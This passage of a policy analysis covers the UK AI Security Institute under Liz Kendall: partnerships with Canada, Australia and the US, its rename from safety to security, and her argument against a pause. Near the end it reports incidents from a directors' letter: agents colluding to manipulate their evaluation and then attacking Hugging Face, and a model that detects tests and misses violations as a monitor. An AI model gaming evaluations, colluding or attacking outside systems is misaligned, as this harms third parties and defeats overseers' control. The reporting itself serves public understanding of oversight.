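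It is also less distinctively British than Kendall's speech might suggest. Britain coordinated the work, but the network based it "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the American standards agency that houses CAISI. That is normal for a technical standard, but it is another reason to doubt that evaluation made Britain indispensable.

### Canada, Australia and the United States

Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative technology secretary, and her Canadian counterpart, François-Philippe Champagne, agreed the partnership with Canada in May 2024, before Kendall's tenure. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists staff secondments, joint research and shared access to British computing power. The British institute was to share its priority access to a national computing facility with Canada's institute when they worked together, according to the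 *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry.

The most concrete joint work also began before Kendall took office. On 30 July 2025 the UK government announced the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The British institute leads it. Canada's institute is one of its backers and pledged $1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

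In her RUSI speech, Kendall mentioned joint work with Canada on AI security but announced nothing new about it. In July she told the Commons committee that she had spoken to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, about how each country planned to restrict children's use of social media.

The clearest new agreement of her tenure was with Australia. On 25 May 2026 her department announced a memorandum of understanding between the British and Australian institutes, which Narayan was to sign in Canberra that day. The institutes would share information about the abilities of frontier models, compare research findings, develop good practice in testing and possibly exchange staff. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* gives no budget or timetable. The agreement came four weeks after Kendall's speech about working with middle powers and is the best evidence that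 the speech described a real policy. However, the two institutes were already working together in the network.

The agreement with the United States was more ambitious and went less well. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and Donald Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Kendall had been in office for about two weeks, so officials must have done most of the negotiating under Kyle. The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Under one clause, the institute and CAISI were to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the clause "strengthens and refocuses" their existing partnership.

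The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spending money. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, so cooperation between the two countries' AI testers depended on trade talks. Within three months, in December 2025, the United States suspended the technology deal because American officials were frustrated with British trade barriers, including rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

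*US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, concludes that Britain needed the deal to show that it was still an attractive partner after Brexit, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many. This imbalance made it easier for the United States to suspend talks. BISI expected them to resume in January 2026, but in April Kendall was still speaking of the deal's "potential benefits", which suggests that it had delivered little by then.

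Technical cooperation continued after the suspension. The American standards agency, NIST, publicised the network's points of agreement in February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the United States was still a member when the network completed its guidance in July. The network had no trade conditions attached, and for the institute's purposes it was more durable than the deal between the two leaders.

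On 30 November 2026, four months after Kendall left, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on such rules but needs the support of the United States and China.

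## The change of emphasis from safety to security

The institute that Kendall recommended to other countries had been called the AI Security Institute for less than seven months when she took office. Critics of the new name feared that the government was abandoning part of the institute's original work, while Kyle and the institute's chair said that little had changed, but the disagreement was partly about words.

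### What the words meant

When Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute, "safety" covered almost anything that could go wrong with AI. Sunak said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Kyle used "security" to cover serious dangers to the country and its people. Most of his examples involved someone misusing AI, but he also included harm that a model might cause without anyone directing it. The human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa defined AI security more narrowly in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), as protecting AI systems from "external threats and malicious actors". She defined AI safety as dealing with every kind of risk, intended or not,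 to systems, society and individuals.

Kendall also spoke of Britain's "national interests", which are wider than its security. In her RUSI speech they included investment, skilled jobs and influence over other countries. A new chip company could serve these interests without making any model safer.

The table applies these meanings to three cases.

| Case | Safety, as Sunak used it | Security, as Kyle used it | AI security, as Rachovitsa defined it |
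|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps a criminal break into computers | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the model is the criminal's tool and not the target |
| A model acts against its operators' instructions | Yes | Yes, if the harm could be serious | No, unless an attacker caused it |
| A biased model rejects job applicants | Yes | No | No, unless someone tampered with the model |

The new name clearly covers the break-in and leaves out the biased hiring model, but the disobedient model is harder to place. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong file is a problem for its user but not for the country. One that breaks into another company's network should concern a security body. Both failures may have the same cause, so researchers who want to prevent the serious one have good reason to study the trivial one too.

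### What Kyle changed

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but that it could not benefit from AI without reducing the risks. In his letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said that a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, including "open" models, which anyone can download.

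The letter also described the institute's ties to defence and intelligence bodies. Its scientists worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. They also worked with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Kyle wrote that the institute would "continue" to work closely with its partners in government, so not all of these ties were new.

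Kyle kept risks "from the models themselves" within the remit. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that the government could not ignore such risks even though nobody yet knew their full extent.

Kyle's department was inconsistent about how much was changing. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release about the new name, said that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of the British approach to AI. But Kyle said in his written statement that they would "continue to be a driving principle", and that the institute's staff had "always focussed on" them.

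The claim of continuity is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise to study bias. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had even invited applications for research grants on AI's effects on society. But the institute could have had these subjects in its remit without spending much time on them. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, argued that it had always worked mainly on extreme risks and that the new name "achieves little". Bhatti, who worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was not defending the government. She wanted an institute that helped people put AI to use.

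### The critics and the defence

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the links with defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that frontier models themselves endanger national security when armed forces use them, because attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses and extract sensitive data used in training. She feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would clear these systems for use too early. She wanted independent testing, insulated from industry partnerships.

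Kyle had described a more limited role for the defence scientists, who would help assess what models could do rather than approve them for military use. Closer contact with security agencies could also give testers the secret information some tests require.

Khlaaf's point about industry is harder to answer. A company can present a test as an endorsement. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it cited the institute's testing of Fable 5 in its protest against the American order. Ties with companies also grew under Kendall. In May 2026 the institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. The institute needs companies' permission to see their models, so it is not insulated from them under either name.

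Other critics worried more about the loss of work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that the government would leave powerful internet platforms to make decisions about the data used to train models.

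Kyle's defence was that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge helped develop ways to reduce discrimination, and the department also worked on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are reliable and fair). There is a reasonable case for this division, because an expert on biological weapons has little to contribute to a study of recruitment software. British equality law also applies to employers who use such software. But the programmes Kyle named, as he described them, did not replace a government team that could test the leading models for bias.

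Kendall continued to support assurance, and in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026) she mentioned an £11 million fund for it. Her reason was that businesses would not adopt AI tools they did not trust. She did not mention bias. Birtwistle's warning about public opinion suggests that Kendall could have argued for work on bias in her own terms, as a condition for the wide use of AI that she wanted.

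Meyer and Rachovitsa suspected that Britain was following Washington. In the week of the renaming, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Rachovitsa compared the institute's public wording with its earlier materials and found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", and that references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to "individual welfare" had gone. In the United States, the standards agency NIST had told scientists who worked with its AI institute to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

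Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered that its focus had been on security "from the start", and called closer work with the national security community the next stage, according to UKAuthority. The United States renamed its own institute in June 2025, four months after Britain, so Britain did not copy the American name. The British government gave separate reasons for its refusal in Paris, including a lack of "practical clarity" about global governance.

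The timing makes American influence plausible, particularly on bias, since the Trump administration was hostile to work on the subject. It is not proof, and neither Meyer nor Rachovitsa produced evidence that the US government had asked for the change. The international network of institutes also removed "safety" from its name. Rachovitsa reported in November 2025 that the network had rejected a British and American proposal to rename it, but its members adopted a name without the word weeks later.

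Meyer also thought that the institute was no longer focusing on AI that escapes human control. Kyle's letter contradicted this 11 days later. In November, Rachovitsa still wrote that the institute worked "only on security risks", which is wrong if "security" has the meaning she gave it.

### What the institute worked on under Kendall

The institute published a new research agenda in 2025, after the renaming and before Kendall arrived. It put "increasing emphasis" on better safeguards, alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and control, according to UKAuthority.

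In a post about the alignment team's agenda, the AI Security Institute said that the team worked on AI systems that could do "egregious harm" while acting autonomously and outside human control, and explicitly excluded misuse. The team would begin by sketching "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, for the most promising alignment methods. It would use the gaps in each argument to identify what researchers still had to find out, then turn those gaps into precise problems that specialists in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, could solve.

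The AI Security Institute listed six kinds of risk as its focus. Cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science" fit the new name easily. The others were autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, meaning the use of AI to manipulate people. Rachovitsa thought the agenda left "little leeway" for research on society and influence, but the institute kept both subjects.

The About page of June 2026 gives a similar picture. The AI Security Institute named seven examples of its research areas there:

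- three on models that might act against human direction (alignment, control and autonomy);
- two on misuse (cyber misuse and safeguards);
- two on effects on people and society (human influence and societal resilience).

None was about discrimination. The list shows which subjects the institute studied, but not how many staff worked on each.

The Alignment Project, the fund of over £15 million that Kendall inherited, was equal to nearly a quarter of the institute's annual budget. This comparison overstates what the institute itself spends on the fund each year, because other organisations also contributed and grants can run for several years. It is still a large sum for research that critics thought might disappear.

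The results that attracted the most attention under Kendall were about hacking, including the Mythos evaluation and the cyber figures in the Frontier AI Trends Report. The institute's blog was more varied. Of four posts from late April and May 2026, two were about cyber abilities, one announced the Microsoft collaboration, and one was about reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Four posts are too few to judge the balance of its publications, but the one on sycophancy shows that the institute still studied everyday effects on users.

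The critics were therefore right about bias, which the institute dropped, but wrong about loss of control, which it continued to study and fund. Kendall changed neither decision, and her department still used the language of safety. In March 2026 Narayan told an MP that "advancing the scientific field of AI safety" would help Britain prepare for advanced AI. Kendall added a new reason for the work, arguing that expertise in security would give Britain influence abroad.

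### Kendall's argument against a pause

At the end of her RUSI speech, Kendall turned to people who wanted to slow AI down. She said there had been calls, "including in Parliament", to "Pause AI", and that a pause would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI will exist whatever Britain decides.
2. A pause would tell talented people that Britain was closed to new ideas and opportunities. This would betray British talent.
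3. Other countries would exploit AI to their own advantage and Britain's disadvantage. This would betray British interests.
4. If Britain continues to develop AI, it can shape the technology to fit its own interests and values.

Kendall concluded that Britain should not pause. She repeated most of the argument at the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June but left out the word "betrayal".

The premise about talent is plausible. The day before the RUSI speech, the government announced an investment in Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by the AI scientist David Silver. If Britain banned such work, its researchers could do it abroad. The premise about shaping AI is weaker. Kendall said in the same speech that a few companies control most of the computing power, so taking part in development does not guarantee much influence.

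The main objection to Kendall's argument is that she was arguing against a British pause, while campaigners want an international one. For example, after she left office, PoliticsHome published an opinion piece titled *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. If every country with advanced AI stopped at the same time, none could exploit Britain's absence, and researchers could not continue the banned work by moving abroad. A ban on superintelligent AI would also leave existing tools in use, so hospitals and businesses could still adopt AI as Kendall wanted.

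Kendall did not answer this objection in either speech. Her side's best reply is that no international pause was available. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Without the United States, a pause would leave out most of the leading companies.

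The lack of tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development was also a practical obstacle. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, acknowledged that these tools did not yet exist and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not ask for an immediate pause. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the plan would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

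A supporter of Kendall could add that an agreement would need people able to check whether companies were complying. Britain had such people at the institute, and would find it harder to keep their knowledge current if it withdrew from AI development. This is a good reason not to pause alone, but it does not show that seeking an international pause would betray anyone. It also gives Britain a reason to help develop the tools that the signatories wanted.

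### The directors' letter to Burnham

Four months after Kendall left, the institute's leaders described the risks to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, much more urgently than she had in her speeches. Henry de Zoete, the director, and Nate Burnikell, the director of research, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the Prime Minister's Office published the letter the next day. Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

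De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go. At the extreme, AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

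ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the figures behind this judgement. OpenAI said that for each day its average researcher worked, that researcher directed AI agents doing nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much work AI does rather than how valuable it is. METR's estimate is more direct. It suggests that models were improving about twice as fast as before because of AI's help.

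Oversight was not keeping up with AI agents. About 30,000 agents worked at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people read only about 50 of those records. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together for five days to manipulate their evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

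The institute's testers tried to disguise their evaluations, but in 85% of runs OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. When GPT-6.2 Astra supervised another model, it missed 19% of the known violations when checking that model's behaviour alone, and 51% when it could also read the model's written reasoning.

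The letter also covered cyber-attacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the letter repeated the institute's estimates of how fast cyber abilities were growing and added that the strongest models since February were improving even faster. Despite the word "security" in the institute's name, the directors' main warning was about loss of control, which can happen without the involvement of a criminal or hostile state.

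The letter is evidence of their priorities in November, after a summer of incidents, but not of what they had told Kendall. They were also more cautious than some reports suggested. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted the institute as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those are Burnham's own words.

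According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, the directors said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after the acceleration had begun. If they were right, a government that waited for certainty would have little time to respond.
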